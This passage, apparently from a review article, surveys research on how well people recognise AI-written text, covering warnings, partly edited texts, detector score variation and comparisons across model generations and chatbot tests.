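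In nearly all of these experiments, readers knew that the text might come from a language model, which may raise their scores a lot. In the chat experiment by Kober and colleagues (2026), which Ramos includes, people who knew that their partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for the others.

The study lists only 21 participants. If each group had ten or eleven, Ramos's method gives plausible ranges of about 55% to 96% for one group and 26% to 77% for the other, and these overlap. The direction of the difference is believable, but its size is very uncertain.

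A warning could help in two ways. In a conversation, people who suspect a chatbot can ask questions to test it. A warning can also make people more willing to answer "AI" without making them better at telling chatbots from humans. Suppose half of the partners are chatbots. A person with a d′ of 2.07 who always gives the likelier answer will be right 85% of the time. If the same person needs such strong evidence to answer "AI" that they recognise only one chatbot in 25, and they never mistake a human for a chatbot, they will be right just 52% of the time.

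Without a warning, most people seem to assume that a person wrote what they are reading. Dolan (2026), in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*, reports on an experiment by Zhu and Molnar with personal messages, such as apologies, that were all written by AI. More than 1,300 Americans took part, according to *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI*, an article by one of the researchers for Katie Couric Media. The researchers told one group that AI had written the messages, a second that a person had, and a third that it could be either. They gave a fourth group no information.

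People who knew that the messages were AI-written judged the sender harshly. Those who were told nothing formed good impressions, as if a person had written the messages. This shows that it usually didn't occur to this second group that AI might have written them. The experiment included no human-written messages, so it can't show how well these people could have told the difference if they had tried.

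Öztürk and colleagues' reviewers had no warning either, and 11 of the 14 said they had not noticed that GPT-4o wrote the article. So people probably notice AI-written text less often in everyday life than in the laboratory. False alarms are probably rarer too, since someone who isn't thinking about AI won't accuse many human writers of using it. An institution that tells its staff to watch for AI-written text should expect them to catch more of it, but also to accuse more human writers wrongly.

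### When a text is partly AI-written

Hit rates and false-alarm rates require each text to have one author, but people often use an LLM to edit their own writing or to turn their notes into prose. Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, tested whether readers could recognise these different uses. They took the introductions of 30 articles from two journals on simulation in healthcare, all from before ChatGPT, and used GPT-4o to make four other versions of each:

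- GPT-4o corrected only the spelling and punctuation.
- GPT-4o edited the text heavily, including its sentence structure.
- GPT-4o wrote a new introduction from bullet points that summarised the original.
- GPT-4o wrote an introduction from the article's title alone.

Five researchers in the field each read one randomly assigned version of every introduction and chose which of the five descriptions fit it. They were right 19% of the time. Guessing at random or always giving the same answer would score about 20%, because there were five possible answers and equally many texts of each kind.

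A score on this task isn't comparable with one on a two-answer task. A reader who recognised every fully human text but could only guess among the other four kinds would be right 40% of the time. Near misses also count as wrong, so calling a lightly edited text "heavily edited" lowers the score as much as calling it fully AI-written.

The raters also estimated what percentage of a text was AI-written, but these more detailed answers don't show an ability to recognize AI writing either. The estimates showed no agreement with the scores of three free detectors, two of which gave higher average scores at each step from fully human to fully AI-written text.

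When the raters called a text fully human or fully AI-written, they may have tended to choose the wrong answer. Among the texts they judged this way, they chose "AI" for 13 of 18 human texts but only 3 of 13 texts that GPT-4o had written from a title. If we treat the answers as independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 90. But there were only five raters, and one or two with a mistaken idea of AI writing could have caused much of the gap.

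Someone has to decide what counts as AI-written before anyone can measure how accurately readers judge text that is part human and part AI. Gehring and Paaßen (2025), in *Assessing LLM Text Detection in Educational Contexts*, distinguish eight levels of student contribution, from an essay written without help to one that software has rewritten to hide its AI origin. They argue that teachers have to choose which levels are acceptable. That choice changes a reader's score even if the reader's answers stay the same.

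Two studies could report quite different hit and false-alarm rates for equally skilled readers if one counts essays rewritten by an LLM as human and the other counts them as AI-written. Suppose a teacher reads equal numbers of three kinds of essay and flags 10% of those written by students alone, 30% of those rewritten by an LLM, and 60% of those composed by an LLM. If the school allows rewriting, the rewritten essays count as human, so the teacher's hit rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 20%. If the school forbids it, they count as AI-written, so the hit rate is 45% and the false-alarm rate is 10%.

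### Has AI-written text become harder to recognise?

Average scores have changed little over the years. *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2023) reports that its more than 3,000 participants averaged no more than 60% accuracy on any type of media. The 2026 estimate by Kalashnikova and colleagues is 59%. Ramos also concludes that people have not become meaningfully better at detection, or at least not fast enough to keep up with the technology.

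But similar averages don't show that the task has stayed equally hard. The models have improved, readers have seen more AI-written text, and researchers have changed the genres, prompts and questions. These changes could cancel out. A study's publication date is also a poor guide to the model it tested, since several of the 2025 and 2026 studies that Ramos found used versions of GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

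Even detection software gets very different results in different studies. Creo and Ranganath compare published tests of a detector called Fast-DetectGPT. The tests used the same ranking measure as Jabarian and Imas's audit, on which guessing scores 0.5. The paper that introduced the detector reported 0.99, and later papers reported 0.84, 0.55 and 0.46. Creo and Ranganath suggest that selective reporting, the choice of texts, harder test sets and better language models could all have contributed. If one detector's score can vary that much, a difference of five points between two groups of human readers in different years means very little.

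Comparisons within a single experiment are more reliable. Clark and colleagues' untrained workers did better than chance with GPT-2's texts but not with GPT-3's, which is good evidence that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 made recognition harder. Differences between later models don't follow such a simple pattern. In *Can Humans Tell?*, readers rated news texts by much smaller, freely available models no differently from GPT-4o's. Hack and colleagues' urologists could barely recognise Claude Sonnet 4.6's abstracts but did somewhat better with GPT-5.5's, though both models were current at the time.

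How people use a model can matter more than which model they use. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes live chats in which judges had to decide which of two partners was human and which was an AI. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular kind of person, judges chose it as the human 73% of the time. Without those instructions, they chose it 36% of the time, according to PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. They chose GPT-4o 21% of the time and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

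The researchers later repeated the test with GPT-5, and judges chose it as the human 59% of the time. The judges were different people and had up to 15 minutes for each chat, longer than in the original test, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5 is worse than GPT-4.5 at passing for a person.

It is also unclear whether readers get better at recognizing AI-written text as they see more of it. Temple University reports that people who used smartphones and social media more were more likely to mistake AI-written text for human writing. This is only a correlation, and people who write with LLMs every day have been extremely good at telling the two apart. To separate the effects of better models and better readers, researchers could give the same people texts by several generations of models, all written for the same tasks with the same prompts, and repeat the test with new readers every year.
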